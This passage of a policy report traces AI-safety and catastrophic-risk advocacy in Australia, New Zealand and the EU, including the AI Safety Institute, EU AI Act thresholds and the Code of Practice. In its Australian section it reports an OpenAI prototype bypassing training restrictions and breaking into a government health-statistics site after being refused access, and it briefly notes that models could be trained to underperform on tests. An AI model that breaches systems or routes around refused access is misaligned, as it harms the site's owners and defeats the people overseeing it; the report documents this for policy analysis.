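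On 25 November 2025 the government announced that it would set up the institute. In *Unions welcome new AI Safety Institute* (2025), the ACTU welcomed the decision, saying the institute would help protect workers whose content and jobs AI had already affected. The Business Council of Australia had also asked for an institute. In *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government's AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025), Australians for AI Safety thanked the government and credited the hundreds of people who had signed letters and contacted members of parliament. It also cited a University of Queensland survey in which 90% of respondents said they would trust AI more if Australia had such an institute. The question was a leading one, since few people would say that a safety body makes them trust something less.

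### What the institute does

The government says the institute has three goals: to test and analyse new AI models and applications, to help regulators respond to risks, and to shape AI development and international rules in Australia's interests. These are close to Chaney's three functions, but she wanted the institute to be independent, and it is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. It has its own technical specialists and works with the national science agency, CSIRO, and the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency. Australia has also taken part in joint tests with other countries' institutes, including tests of how models behave in different languages and whether AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) leak data or commit fraud.

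The institute depends on cooperation for its access to frontier AI. It has signed memorandums of understanding with some of the leading companies, and in May 2026 it made a similar agreement with its British counterpart. According to the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, the two institutes will share research and information on what the newest systems can do, and may exchange staff. This is the "seat at the table" that Sadler had promised. The institute cannot fine a company, keep a product off the market or compel a company to hand over a model. When it finds a problem, it advises whichever regulator has the power to act.

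In *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (July 2026), Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, reported that its early work included studying what happens when AI agents deal with one another unsupervised. It was also working with CSIRO on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with their users' goals and values. Its head, the philosopher and air force reservist Kate Conroy, plans to cover both present harms, especially to vulnerable people, and frontier risks.

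Weatherall put the budget at A$29.4 million over four years, or about A$7.4 million a year, just below the range that Good Ancestors had proposed. Singapore, with about a fifth of Australia's population, spends around A$11 million a year on its institute. Britain allocated about A$460 million to its institute in its 2025 spending review.

Before the institute opened, Good Ancestors polled 139 people with expertise in AI safety and policy. Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026) reported that more than half would not take a job there if funding fell below $10 million a year. Ninety per cent would turn one down if the culture were overly bureaucratic, which is a risk for any unit inside a government department. Asked about its mission, 58% wanted the institute to cover both catastrophic risks and broader harms such as bias, 31% catastrophic risks alone, and 11% broader harms alone. The government chose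 both, which matched the most common view among the specialists polled. But a budget of this size is small for two missions, and complaints about scams and fake images will reach ministers more often than warnings about loss of control.

### Why the guardrails failed and partly came back

The government had already made more progress on the second request. In September 2024 Husic's department proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, such as a duty to find and manage foreseeable risks, and suggested an AI Act as one way to impose them. Good Ancestors' *Mandatory Guardrails* supported the general direction but objected to a single set of rules for every model, developer and user. A bank that buys a program to sort loan applications cannot inspect how the underlying model was trained, while the company that trained it does not know how the bank will use it. Identical duties would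 be too heavy for the bank and too light for the developer. Good Ancestors wanted frontier developers to bear the heaviest obligations. The consultation lasted only four weeks, so Good Ancestors had no time to agree a joint position with the rest of Australians for AI Safety.

A week after announcing the institute, the government published its National AI Plan, which omitted the guardrails. In the plan's chapter *Keep Australians safe*, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources reasoned that Australia already has strong laws in areas such as privacy, consumer protection and online safety, most of which apply whatever technology a company uses. Existing regulators would enforce these laws, and the institute would advise them and help to spot gaps. The government left open the option of legislating later if that proved insufficient.

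Ministers said little about why they had changed course. Henry Fraser, a legal scholar, pointed out in IDM's *Australia just outlined more 'AI safety' priorities* that two and a half years of consultation had found existing laws inadequate. He added that the proposal disappeared when Ayres replaced Husic, and that the government also scrapped an expert advisory body on AI after spending 15 months and A$200,000 setting it up. The change of minister is probably part of the reason. Husic had spent years on the guardrails and would have had to explain dropping them, while Ayres had no such history with them.

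Trade may have been another reason the government dropped its proposed guardrails for high-risk AI. In March 2025 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and X, complained about the proposals to the US government. It also asked Donald Trump to take up Australia's law on payments for news as part of his trade disputes. Sadler told readers of The Strategist at the time that an AI Act might face "a rocky political path", and that an institute would protect Australian interests without the same risk. The National AI Plan, which dropped the guardrails, also announced that Australia and the United States would develop a Technology Prosperity Deal covering AI. No minister has said that the government dropped the guardrails to secure the deal, so the link remains circumstantial.

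The difference between the two requests explains at least as much. An institute costs taxpayers a little and obliges no company to do anything, so the unions and the Business Council could both support it. An Act would have imposed costs on thousands of Australian firms as well as a few American ones, and each would have had a reason to argue over the details. Asking for both at once may even have made the Act easier to drop, because a government that grants one of two requests can claim to have listened.

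The question reopened in July 2026, when Albanese promised national standards for AI and set up an *Office of AI* in his own department, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, to draft them. At first the mandatory requirements mainly concerned copyright and the energy and water that large data centres use. The Australian Academy of Science's *To make AI work for Australia's interests* reported that Australian researchers and companies had lost access to the most advanced models a month earlier, when the United States restricted them to its own nationals. Sadler had warned about this kind of dependence the year before, although neither an institute nor an Act would have prevented it. The academy recommended investing in Australian research and computing.

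In June 2026 an OpenAI prototype bypassed restrictions during training and broke into an Australian government website that holds health statistics. OpenAI told the government only in September, in a message to a general inbox that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (Mayger, 2026) reported that the model reached private files but no sensitive personal data. On 10 November, within about two months of learning of the breach, the government announced a new regulator and mandatory duties for frontier AI companies.

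| | Guardrails proposal, September 2024 | National AI Plan, December 2025 | Proposal of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers and users of AI in high-risk settings | Whoever existing laws already cover | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia |
| Main duties | Ten guardrails, including procedures to find and manage risks | No new general duties for AI | Security controls, risk management, independent evaluation, rapid reporting of incidents, published safety frameworks |
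| Enforcement | Several options, including an AI Act | Existing regulators, with advice from the institute | A new regulator with "significant penalties", helped by the institute |
| Status | Dropped | Government policy | Legislation due in parliament in 2027 |

The new proposal puts the main burden on the companies that build the most capable models, as Good Ancestors had urged in 2024. A government whose website an AI company's model has just entered would naturally start with AI companies, so the resemblance is not evidence of influence. The proposal also omits much of what the guardrails would have done for people wrongly refused a loan or a job by an automated system. It therefore gives less to those who wanted the guardrails because of discrimination than to those who feared loss of control.

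The law firm Piper Alderman observed in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) that the government had set no start date and no threshold for which models count as frontier AI. The government also had not said whether regulators could use what a company discloses in an incident report against that company. If they can, companies will be tempted to report as little as the law allows. The cross-agency review that followed the breach recommended exploring protections against such use, and the government accepted all 18 of its recommendations. One of them raises the possibility of a new "failure to prevent" offence for a company that takes no reasonable steps to stop its model from doing harm.

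Chetan Arora, a software researcher at Monash University, thought the proposal was only half of what was needed, arguing in The AIMN's *Monash experts* (2026) that reporting reveals a breach only after it has happened. The agent had a vague goal and no instruction to stop, so when the portal refused it access, it looked for a way around. He wanted companies to write down what each agent they deploy may do alone, what needs a person's approval and what it must never do, and to make it halt when it is denied access. Such a rule would be harder to check than a reporting deadline, because an inspector would have to test how the agent behaves as well as read the document.

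### Pandemics and disasters

Good Ancestors began with wider interests than AI. In a submission to the Department of Home Affairs, the charity, then called Good Ancestors Policy, described its purpose as reducing existential risk. It complained that Australian disaster management concentrated on fires, floods and storms, although rarer catastrophes made up most of the danger. Several members of the public sent the department almost identical arguments. Watkins, for example, wrote that fires, floods and storms together are less likely to kill the average Australian than a fall from a ladder. Watkins also repeated Good Ancestors' figure that a catastrophic disaster is at least 15 times more likely to kill them than a traffic accident.

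About 1,300 people a year die on Australian roads, so a figure 15 times as high implies nearly 20,000 deaths a year on average, or about 0.07% of the population. That equals roughly a 7% chance per century of a disaster that kills every Australian, or a much higher chance of one that kills some of them. Police record road deaths, whereas the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe comes from expert judgement, and estimates vary widely. An official could accept that such events are neglected without accepting that they are a thousand times as dangerous as floods and fires.

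In 2022 the Australian parliament considered a bill to spend A$200 million a year on reducing disaster risk. In its submission, *Disaster ready fund*, the charity Good Ancestors asked for the bill to cover catastrophic disasters explicitly. Murn later complained in another public submission that the fund had spent nothing on natural catastrophes and almost half its money on bushfires. Good Ancestors has since claimed that it persuaded the government to change the rules of a fund so that grants could address global catastrophic risks, but it did not name the fund. Such a change lets a council apply for a grant to prepare for a volcanic winter, but does not make any council likely to choose that over a firebreak.

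Good Ancestors does some of its pandemic work under another name, Australians for Pandemic Prevention. Good Ancestors' *Australians for Pandemic Prevention* explains that the separate name signals national collaboration in a field that already has many established experts. Good Ancestors Policy (2023) argued to the official inquiry into the government's COVID-19 response that Australia should learn from that pandemic without "over-learning" from it, because the next one could differ. It wanted planners to allow for a worse disease, and for one that had been engineered or had escaped from a laboratory. Good Ancestors' *Commonwealth COVID Inquiry* lists its other recommendations, including cleaner indoor air and research into germ-killing ultraviolet light. The coalition asked the new Australian Centre for Disease Control to put prevention first, whether an outbreak was natural, accidental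 or deliberate.

The inquiry reported in October 2024 and recommended that the government finish setting up the centre. A year later the government introduced bills to make it an independent agency with its own legal basis, and the Australian Academy of Science's *Submission—Australian Centre for Disease Control bills* (2025) supported them. Labor had promised such a centre before Good Ancestors took up the subject, so the charity was trying to influence the centre's priorities more than whether it would exist. The inquiry leaned towards responding to diseases that have already appeared. It asked for legal frameworks on border control, quarantine, essential workers and the national medical stockpile.

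At state level, the charity asked Victoria to take responsibility for diseases that jump from animals to people. According to Good Ancestors' *Victoria Biosecurity Strategy*, the state's draft biosecurity strategy recognised the link between animal and human health but proposed no specific measures to reduce the risk. The May 2026 campaign for checks on imported synthetic DNA continues this work. At federal level, the Department of Home Affairs coordinates a group of agencies on synthetic biology and AI. In the National AI Plan, the government committed to consider how its crisis management framework should handle harms from AI.

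### New Zealand as a refuge

In New Zealand, the best-known work on catastrophe comes from two researchers rather than an advocacy group. Matt Boyd runs a small research company, Adapt Research, and Nick Wilson is a professor of public health at the University of Otago. They study which islands could keep a complex society running after a global catastrophe and then help the rest of humanity rebuild, whereas a government would normally ask only how many of its own citizens would survive.

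Their first ranking, published in *Risk Analysis* in 2020, concerned extreme pandemics. They scored 20 island states with more than 250,000 people and no land borders from 0 to 1 on nine aspects of location, population, resources and society. Australia ranked first at 0.71, followed by New Zealand at 0.68 and Iceland at 0.64. No other country scored above 0.54. The reasoning was that a country that can close its border before an infection arrives, and feed itself while the border stays shut, might escape a disease that kills most people elsewhere. COVID-19 tested the first part within months, when New Zealand shut its border and for a time eliminated the virus.

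In a second study, published in the same journal in 2022, Boyd and Wilson compared how 38 island countries would cope with abrupt sunlight reduction, the danger that ORCG had studied in Argentina. They first assessed which countries could still grow enough food in a severe nuclear winter, then used 13 indicators, including energy supply and manufacturing, to judge which societies would keep functioning. Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu did best. Australia has an enormous food surplus, but its close military ties with the United States make it a more likely target in a nuclear war.

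The study then looked more closely at New Zealand, and the results were less reassuring. New Zealand exports several times as much food energy as its people eat, much of it from dairy farming, so fuel is a more immediate problem than hunger. The country closed its only oil refinery in 2022 and now imports all its petrol and diesel. If tankers stopped coming, farmers could run out of diesel for tractors and milk lorries within months, and food would spoil on farms while cities went short. Spare parts for the electricity grid and most medicines also come from abroad. Boyd and Wilson concluded that failures like these could cause society to break down quickly, even in a country with plenty of food.

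This is a useful correction to the ranking. Scores built from present statistics describe how well a country works while trade continues, but a rich trading economy may lose more than a poorer one when trade ends. The Solomon Islands and Vanuatu depend less on imported machinery, so many of their people would notice the loss of trade in hospitals before they noticed it in farming. But these countries could do much less to rebuild industry elsewhere. A single ranking tends to hide the fact that a country good at surviving may be poor at helping the world recover.

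Boyd and Wilson have called for planning for fuel, food and transport without trade. They prefer measures that also bring benefits in ordinary times, such as local biofuel, which would help after an earthquake or an oil crisis. They have also proposed a public register of national risks and a parliamentary commissioner for extreme risks, who would be independent and report to parliament rather than to ministers. New Zealand already has a similar commissioner for the environment, but no government is known to have created the extreme-risks post. New Zealand law does require departments to publish briefings on long-term issues at least every three years, which gives such researchers a regular opportunity to comment.

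The work is connected to longtermism because it examines whether New Zealanders could restart civilisation. For a longtermist, doing so could be the most valuable thing the country ever does, but someone who cares only about present New Zealanders has little reason to ask the question. How much longtermist donors have contributed to the work is unconfirmed.

### Elections, consultations and distance

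Both countries regularly invite public comment on policy, and in Australia Good Ancestors has often responded. Consultations suit small groups because a department has to deal with a well-argued submission whoever wrote it, and because a coalition can send many at once. But the department chooses the question. Good Ancestors could ask for a narrower version of the guardrails in 2024, but no submission could save the proposal once the government had lost interest.

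Independents can draw attention to an issue while the major parties have no position on it, as Pocock and Chaney did by promoting the institute. Chaney later pressed the government over the OpenAI breach at a parliamentary inquiry in October 2026. In response to her question, the federal police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had opened no investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Independents seldom win seats in New Zealand, where most members of parliament come from party lists or win constituencies for large parties, so an advocate there has to persuade a party or a department.

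Voting is compulsory in Australia and voluntary in New Zealand. Where nearly everyone votes, a campaign cannot win by getting a few committed supporters to the polls, and mild worries that most people share matter more. Good Ancestors' arguments suited such an electorate because it quoted surveys of the whole population and talked about trust, jobs and scams as well as catastrophe. There is little sign that the scorecard changed how anyone voted, and AI was a minor issue in an election about the cost of living. By late 2026 AI had become a big enough issue for Albanese to say that AI companies needed "social licence", though much of the public anger concerned data centres and copyright.

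Distance protects Australia and New Zealand from some dangers, but not from software. An ocean can delay a virus and keep a country out of a war, and the southern hemisphere would cool less in a nuclear winter, which is why Boyd and Wilson rank these two countries so high. But the OpenAI agent reached the health portal over the internet, and the people who could have stopped it worked for a company on the other side of the Pacific.

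## Europe: influencing AI law from Brussels and national capitals

Australia learned of the OpenAI break-in only when the company chose to report it. The European Union has more leverage over such companies because any firm that wants to sell to the roughly 450 million people in its single market must follow EU rules, wherever it has its headquarters. The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets such rules for artificial intelligence. It offered longtermists in countries without a frontier developer a way to bind developers elsewhere.

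### The argument from the reach of EU law

The EU's influence over products sold elsewhere is known as the Brussels effect. Making two versions of a product for two markets costs money, so a large company may prefer to build one version that meets the strictest rules and sell it everywhere. EU law then changes what people buy in countries that had no say in it, such as Chile or Japan. ORCG used this argument to explain why a Spanish-speaking group should work on European legislation. Four ORCG researchers added in *The EU AI Act* (Bas, Salinas and colleagues, 2024) that other countries could learn from the first comprehensive AI law and copy it. This could happen even if no company changed its products outside Europe.

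The Brussels effect should be strongest for duties that companies must carry out before release. A developer trains a frontier model once, at enormous cost. If, to sell the model in Europe, it tests whether the model can help with biological weapons, it has the results for every other market too. Duties after release are easier to confine to one region, because a company can keep activity records only for its European customers.

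A company can also avoid the rules by releasing a model late in Europe or not at all, and the smaller its European sales, the less it loses by doing so. The Act mainly covers models that companies put on the EU market, so it does much less about a dangerous model that a developer uses only internally. It also excludes military uses, as the UN's panel on AI does. Political pressure also limits the law. *One year of the AI Act*, by the European digital-rights network EDRi, complained that some EU lawmakers were giving in to technology lobbies backed by the Trump administration and were ready to postpone or pause the law. Countries that rely on the reach of EU law depend on the EU's willingness to enforce it against American companies.

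### ORCG's plan for Spain

ORCG saw two opportunities in Spain. The Spanish government had agreed to run the first regulatory sandbox for the Act, a supervised trial in which companies apply the rules before they become binding. Spain would also hold the presidency of the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate laws, in the second half of 2023. *Proposals for the AI Regulatory Sandbox in Spain* explained to effective altruists that its recommendations rested on the hope that other member states would adopt the auditing practices Spain worked out first.

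Riesgos Catastróficos Globales gave a fuller account in *Gestión de riesgos de la inteligencia artificial en España* (2023), a report on managing AI risk in Spain. It divides the risks into two kinds. Adversarial risks have an identifiable culprit, such as a criminal who uses AI for a cyber attack, or an AI system that pursues its own goals against human interests. Structural risks, such as mass unemployment or the spread of biased decisions, come from using AI on a large scale. The researchers treated AI systems that pursue their own goals as an unprecedented source of danger, but they also discussed at length lost jobs and discrimination in courts and mortgage lending.

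They made nine recommendations and, for most of them, named the Spanish bodies that should act. The central ones deal with the most powerful models in sequence:

- Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, would search the EU's planned register of AI systems for any trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps of training. Only GPT-4 was then thought to exceed that figure.
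- Developers would register such a system at least three months before selling it, and eventually before training it.
- Independent auditors would examine the company's management, the model itself and its uses. The company would pay, and the auditors would work through controlled access so that the model could not leak.
- The national cybersecurity institute would assemble paid specialists, from chemists to lawyers, to look for ways to misuse the model.
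- Developers would share anonymous reports of incidents and have plans ready to withdraw a harmful product.

The researchers acknowledged that Spain had no company to which the strictest of these rules would apply. The country's largest public supercomputer, MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona, has a peak speed of 314 petaflops, or 3.14 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. Running nonstop at that speed, it would need about a year to perform 10²⁵ operations. AI training can use less precise arithmetic, which runs faster, so training would take less time. Riesgos Catastróficos Globales argued that Europe should practise monitoring on smaller projects first. It proposed that anyone who asked for more than half of a European public supercomputer to train a model should have to show good risk management, and lose access for breaking the rules.

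ORCG later looked at more positive uses for these machines in *Compute for Good* (Bas and Acelas, 2024), which studied how Europe could use its public supercomputers for AI. According to ORCG, the paper recommended beneficial applications, safety research and model evaluations, along with a trial of a "CERN for AI", a shared laboratory modelled on the European physics centre. The idea suits Europe, which lacks frontier AI companies but already owns large computers.

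Ibán García del Blanco, a Spanish socialist member of the European Parliament, warmly endorsed the 2023 report in a foreword written that September. He wrote about democratic control of technology and called equal access to good AI education the cornerstone of Europe's democratic future, but he did not discuss machines that pursue their own goals. His foreword, like the one an Argentine official wrote for ORCG's food study, shows that ORCG could win a politician's support for its work without winning agreement on which risk matters most.

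The sandbox took longer than ORCG had expected and covered different systems. Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation (2024) opened the first call for applicants on 23 December 2024, months after the Act had become law, and restricted it to "high-risk" systems. The Act uses this term for systems with sensitive uses, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, regardless of how powerful the model is. The stated aim was to help Spanish businesses comply. At the closing event on 12 June 2026, which the European Commission's AI Office attended, Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation (2026) gave diplomas to the 11 systems that had completed the trial.

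Such a trial could not test the rules for frontier models. ORCG's advice on ordinary risk management was more relevant, since the Act does not say how much effort a developer must make to foresee harm. ORCG had wanted the sandbox to settle such questions through practice. The ministry has published technical guides based on the trial that other countries can use, which was half of ORCG's plan. ORCG was in contact with AESIA in 2024, but it is unconfirmed whether its recommendations influenced the guides.

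### The last months of negotiation

The Spanish presidency of the EU Council was the more urgent opportunity to influence the AI Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal had classified AI by use, so a program that marks exams would have faced stricter rules than one that filters spam. This works poorly for a model that can do both and also write computer viruses. In 2023 the European Parliament therefore added Article 28b to its draft, which set duties for the developers of foundation models.

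Bas and colleagues judged Article 28b generally adequate but too vague. Each duty was only about a sentence long. Testing by independent experts appeared as an example of how a developer might reach "appropriate levels" of safety, so a company could treat it as a suggestion. The article also contained almost nothing on what a developer must do after release. The researchers argued that competition made these problems worse, because a developer that spends more on caution than its rivals falls behind.

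The Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle the final text of an EU law in closed meetings called trilogues, so an outside group that wants to change the text has to reach someone who attends. In October 2023, *RCG Position Paper* (Bas, 2023) set out six requests to negotiators. Its first page had a paragraph for each request that they could paste into the law. Bas wanted a separate class of frontier models under stricter rules. Limiting those rules to a few companies would answer the complaint that the Act burdened small developers, and would also justify asking more of the large ones.

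Bas suggested a starting threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the figure in ORCG's report on Spain. A training run's total computation is the chips' combined speed multiplied by the share of it that training uses, usually 30 to 40%, and by the length of the run. A run on 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, used at 35% for 30 days, would perform about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. The resulting model would count as a frontier model under Bas's October proposal but fall just short of the threshold in the earlier report.

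Bas, in *Operationalising the definition of highly capable AI*, then advised against writing any number into the law, because algorithms improve. He cited estimates that the computing power needed for a given performance in language models halves every 5 to 13 months. After 26 months, a developer could match an older model with between a quarter and about a thirty-seventh of the original computing power. A fixed threshold would therefore miss a growing number of capable models each year. Bas wanted the law to define very capable models by their abilities and the size of the training run, and the Commission to set and revise the figures. He added that regulators could give older models less attention as experts learn to manage their risks, which would be a reason to raise the threshold.

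Computing power is an imperfect measure even when it is up to date. Bas acknowledged that some abilities do not grow with it, and that a small model built to design drugs could also design poisons. He considered other criteria, such as scores on standard tests, the number of users and whether a system has access to the internet. He thought the tests were not yet reliable, since a developer could train a model to do badly on them. Computing power could at least be measured, and an auditor could check a company's claim against its budget, equipment and the size of the model.

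Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) warned that the thresholds might be poor measures of risk in such a young field, and recommended rejecting the tier for general-purpose systems used at scale. Bas had conceded the technical point but proposed improving the measure over time. Google was also one of the few companies that would have to obey the stricter rules.

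Governments with AI companies of their own objected too. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* reported that France, Germany and Italy did not support Spain's approach to foundation models days before what might be the last trilogue. France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, both promising young developers. According to *Prominent Scholars and Organizations Back Spanish Approach for Managing AI Risks*, researchers, think tanks and civil society groups signed an open letter supporting the Spanish approach. They argued that strict duties for the large developers would protect the smaller firms that build on their models.

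Some supporters of regulation objected to this version of it. AlgorithmWatch, a digital-rights group, thought the presidency's proposal would delay the duty to monitor systemic risks until models became more powerful, and that the focus on future risk diverted attention. It also feared that developers could escape responsibility by forbidding misuse in their terms of service. ORCG shared this last concern, and Bas had proposed making a model's original developer and the firm that adapts it jointly liable for the harm it does.

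### What the Act and the Code contain

Negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023. It introduced a category of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which is close to what Bas called frontier models. The Act leaves much of the detail to a code of practice, which followed in July 2025. The table compares ORCG's six requests with the Act and the code.

| ORCG's request, October 2023 | AI Act, 2024 | Code of practice, 2025 |
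|---|---|---|
| A class of frontier models, starting at 10²⁴ FLOP | A class with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP; the Commission can change the figure | A safety chapter for the same models |
| Testing by independent experts | Evaluation and simulated attacks, which the developer may run itself | Outside evaluators as well, with exceptions |
| Risk management throughout a model's life | A duty to assess and reduce systemic risks | A written framework that states which risks the company accepts |
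| Control after release, with logs and plans for incidents | A duty to report serious incidents and possible remedies | Reports within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| An independent AI Office with its own legal personality | An AI Office inside the Commission | No provision |
| No exemption for open-source frontier models | No exemption for models with systemic risk | Covers open models too |

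The Act came closest to ORCG's wishes on open-source models. A developer loses control of a model once anyone can download it, so Bas thought it especially important to test such models before release. The largest gap is the AI Office, which is part of the Commission rather than an independent agency. Its officials work for commissioners who also have to deal with Washington over trade, and an independent agency would find it easier to fine an American company during a tariff dispute. The Act's compute threshold is closer to the one in ORCG's report on Spain than to those in ORCG's later papers. Lawmakers wrote the threshold into the Act, against Bas's advice, but let the Commission revise it.

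ORCG was careful in claiming credit. In its *Retrospective of our contribution to the EU AI Act*, it thanked the Spanish presidency and said it had "contributed with information" to a formula that ties duties to criteria such as computing power. The dates suggest that its contribution was modest. According to Bas's note, the presidency had proposed its category of very capable models before he wrote his definition, and other think tanks had also argued for tiers.

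### Working on the Code

Drafting the Code was a far more open process than the trilogues. Independent experts wrote the text and circulated drafts, and more than 1,400 stakeholders from industry, universities, civil society and the creative professions took part, according to *The GPAI Code of Practice* (Gil Gasiola, 2025). ORCG joined several of the working groups in 2024. A small organisation could comment directly on the rules for the world's largest AI companies, but so could over a thousand others, and the experts decided which comments to use.

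This openness to experts also drew criticism. Bryson (2025), in *Feedback on version 3, GPAI Code of Practice for the EU's AI Act*, reported a concern that the drafting was a "Trojan Horse" through which amateurs with past or present ties to technology companies could bypass the EU's normal procedures. In March 2025, the lawmakers who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, objecting that the latest draft made it "entirely voluntary" to assess many risks to fundamental rights and democracy, which they had never intended (*Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, 2025).

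The final Code requires companies that sign it to assess four risks in every case: loss of control, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but have more freedom in deciding which ones apply. The four fixed risks are much like the ones longtermists worry about, though many people outside longtermism share those worries. Digital-rights groups distrusted the process because it gave these risks priority.

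The two camps also had different tools. European AI & Society Fund (2024) pointed public-interest groups towards technical standards and strategic litigation, meaning court cases chosen to change how authorities apply a law. Litigation usually needs someone who has already suffered harm, such as a woman whom a hiring program rejected, so nobody can sue over a catastrophe that has not happened. Groups concerned with extreme risks therefore have to get their protections into the law beforehand, and depend more on consultations and working groups.

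These channels also leave little room for philosophy. The EU bases the Act largely on its power to regulate the single market, so lawmakers need duties that a provider can carry out and an inspector can check. An argument about trillions of future people is hard to turn into such a duty. Bas therefore wrote of "severe risks to public safety" and proposed thresholds and logs. He mentioned longer-term impacts only as one thing that a company's risk assessment should cover.

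### Other think tanks and countries without a vote

Three more European think tanks have names that suggest a concern with the distant future: the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, Pour Demain ("for tomorrow") in Switzerland and Langsikt ("long view") in Norway. A link to longtermism is unconfirmed for all three.

The Brussels-based Centre for Future Generations defended the same part of the law as ORCG. Its paper *Europe's imperative to shape a safe AI future* argued for keeping foundation models, and especially Article 28b, in the Act. It pointed out that leadership disputes at a major AI company could speed up a global race to build more powerful systems. It also argued that regulating these models could strengthen Europe's position in the AI market, and said that industry leaders and more than 45,000 small digital firms supported doing so. Small firms have reason to support it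 because, as Good Ancestors argued in Australia, they cannot inspect the models they build on. Negotiators eventually replaced Article 28b with the rules on general-purpose models, which kept its substance.

Norwegian and Swiss groups have to work on the AI Act from outside the EU, though the two countries are in different positions. Norway belongs to the European Economic Area, so it adopts most EU single-market law without voting on it. Its officials may join expert groups while the Commission prepares a law, and the Norwegian parliament then passes national rules to apply it. A Norwegian think tank can therefore press its own ministry while the text can still change, and again later over which authority will enforce the law and with what budget.

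Switzerland is outside the EEA and has no duty to adopt the Act. In February 2025 its government decided to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and adapt existing Swiss laws, without copying the EU's rules. Swiss companies that sell AI in the EU must still comply with the Act. A Swiss group can answer the Commission's public consultations, which are open to people outside the EU, or take part in expert processes, as American companies did with the Code. It cannot threaten a member of the European Parliament with lost votes, so its influence depends on doing useful work, such as the detailed legal drafting that Bas supplied.

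### Enforcement at the end of 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine their developers on 2 August 2026. A fine can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, predicted a gradual start in which the AI Office would concentrate on some areas first, because companies cannot change their practices immediately.

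The Code is voluntary, and signing it is only one way to show compliance with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign are still bound by the Act, but the AI Office has to judge their methods case by case, which takes more of its time.

*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by the National Law Review in July 2026, reported that the EU had delayed its rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028. From 2 December 2026, the same amendment bans AI tools that make intimate images of people without their consent or sexual images of children. The delay weakens protection for people refused a job or loan by an automated system, the issue that mattered most to the digital-rights groups. The duties for frontier models, which mattered most to ORCG,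 were not delayed.

Spain is preparing for the later deadlines. On 26 May 2026 its government approved an AI bill that would let other supervisory authorities open sandboxes for their own sectors. According to Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation's *Government successfully concludes Europe's first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026), the authorities that protect fundamental rights in a sector would have to take part. AESIA also plans further calls for applicants. The AI Office in Brussels is the main supervisor of frontier developers, so a group that wants to influence that supervision has less to gain in Madrid now than ORCG did in 2023.

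## Whether to speak of longtermism openly

Bas asked EU negotiators to protect public safety and barely mentioned the distant future. Longtermists disagree about whether this is wise. A group gets a hearing more easily if it doesn't mention its philosophy, which may put off officials who find it strange. But stating the philosophy can help the group find people who share it, and a group that leaves it out may later have to explain why.

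### The Simon Institute's name

In 2021, Stauffer and Seifert chose to be open about longtermism, up to a point. They put "Longterm Governance" in the institute's name partly because they wanted a field of that name to exist. They thought that concern for future generations was already inside the Overton window, the range of ideas people regard as acceptable. They considered looking much further ahead rare "but not off-puttingly exotic", so the institute could start with concern for future generations and gradually increase how many generations officials consider.

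*The Rise of the Constitutional Protection of Future Generations*, on the legal site Verfassungsblog, found that 81 of 196 constitutions mentioned future generations in 2021. But *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?* (Martínez and Winter, 2022) reported that most such references concern the environment or natural resources, and only about a fifth mention future generations on their own. The lawmakers who wrote those clauses were probably thinking more about forests and oil than about extinction.

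The founders also expected a clear name to help them explain themselves, recognise allies and avoid drifting from their purpose without noticing. For example, a UN agency might offer a young institute money to run courses in meeting management, and a few such contracts could turn it into a training company. The founders thought the risk to their reputation was small because they would work quietly, through personal contacts and small meetings.

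They were not as open about effective altruism, the movement they came from. They said that associating with it publicly could damage their reputation, make their work a partisan matter, or conflict with the movement's other activities. The decision looked prudent less than two years later, when prosecutors charged Bankman-Fried and UN officials were keeping their distance from the movement. A diplomat who knew only the institute's name would have had no reason to connect it with him.

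The name was also less explicit than the founders' reasoning suggests. "Longterm governance" could describe work on pensions or climate targets, and an official may welcome it without guessing that the founders care about people who will live thousands of years from now. That ambiguity probably made the name acceptable, but it also made the name less useful for finding people who shared the founders' values.

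### How officials reacted

Within a year, the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance had learned which parts of its message officials disliked. It met optimists who wanted no talk of existential risk, people who asked why unlikely events deserved attention, and officials who found the remedies techno-utopian and at odds with their own idea of a sustainable life within the planet's limits.

The answer to the question about unlikely events is that a 1% chance of losing 5 billion lives means 50 million deaths on average, which is worse than the certain loss of 10 million. This argument persuades only people used to multiplying small chances by large losses, and many of the officials were not. They could also fairly ask where the 1% came from.

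The objection to techno-utopianism is a disagreement about what a good future would be like, so arithmetic does not help to answer it. Someone who hopes that humanity will consume less and live within natural limits may agree that extinction would be terrible but still distrust people who want to prevent it mainly through better technology.

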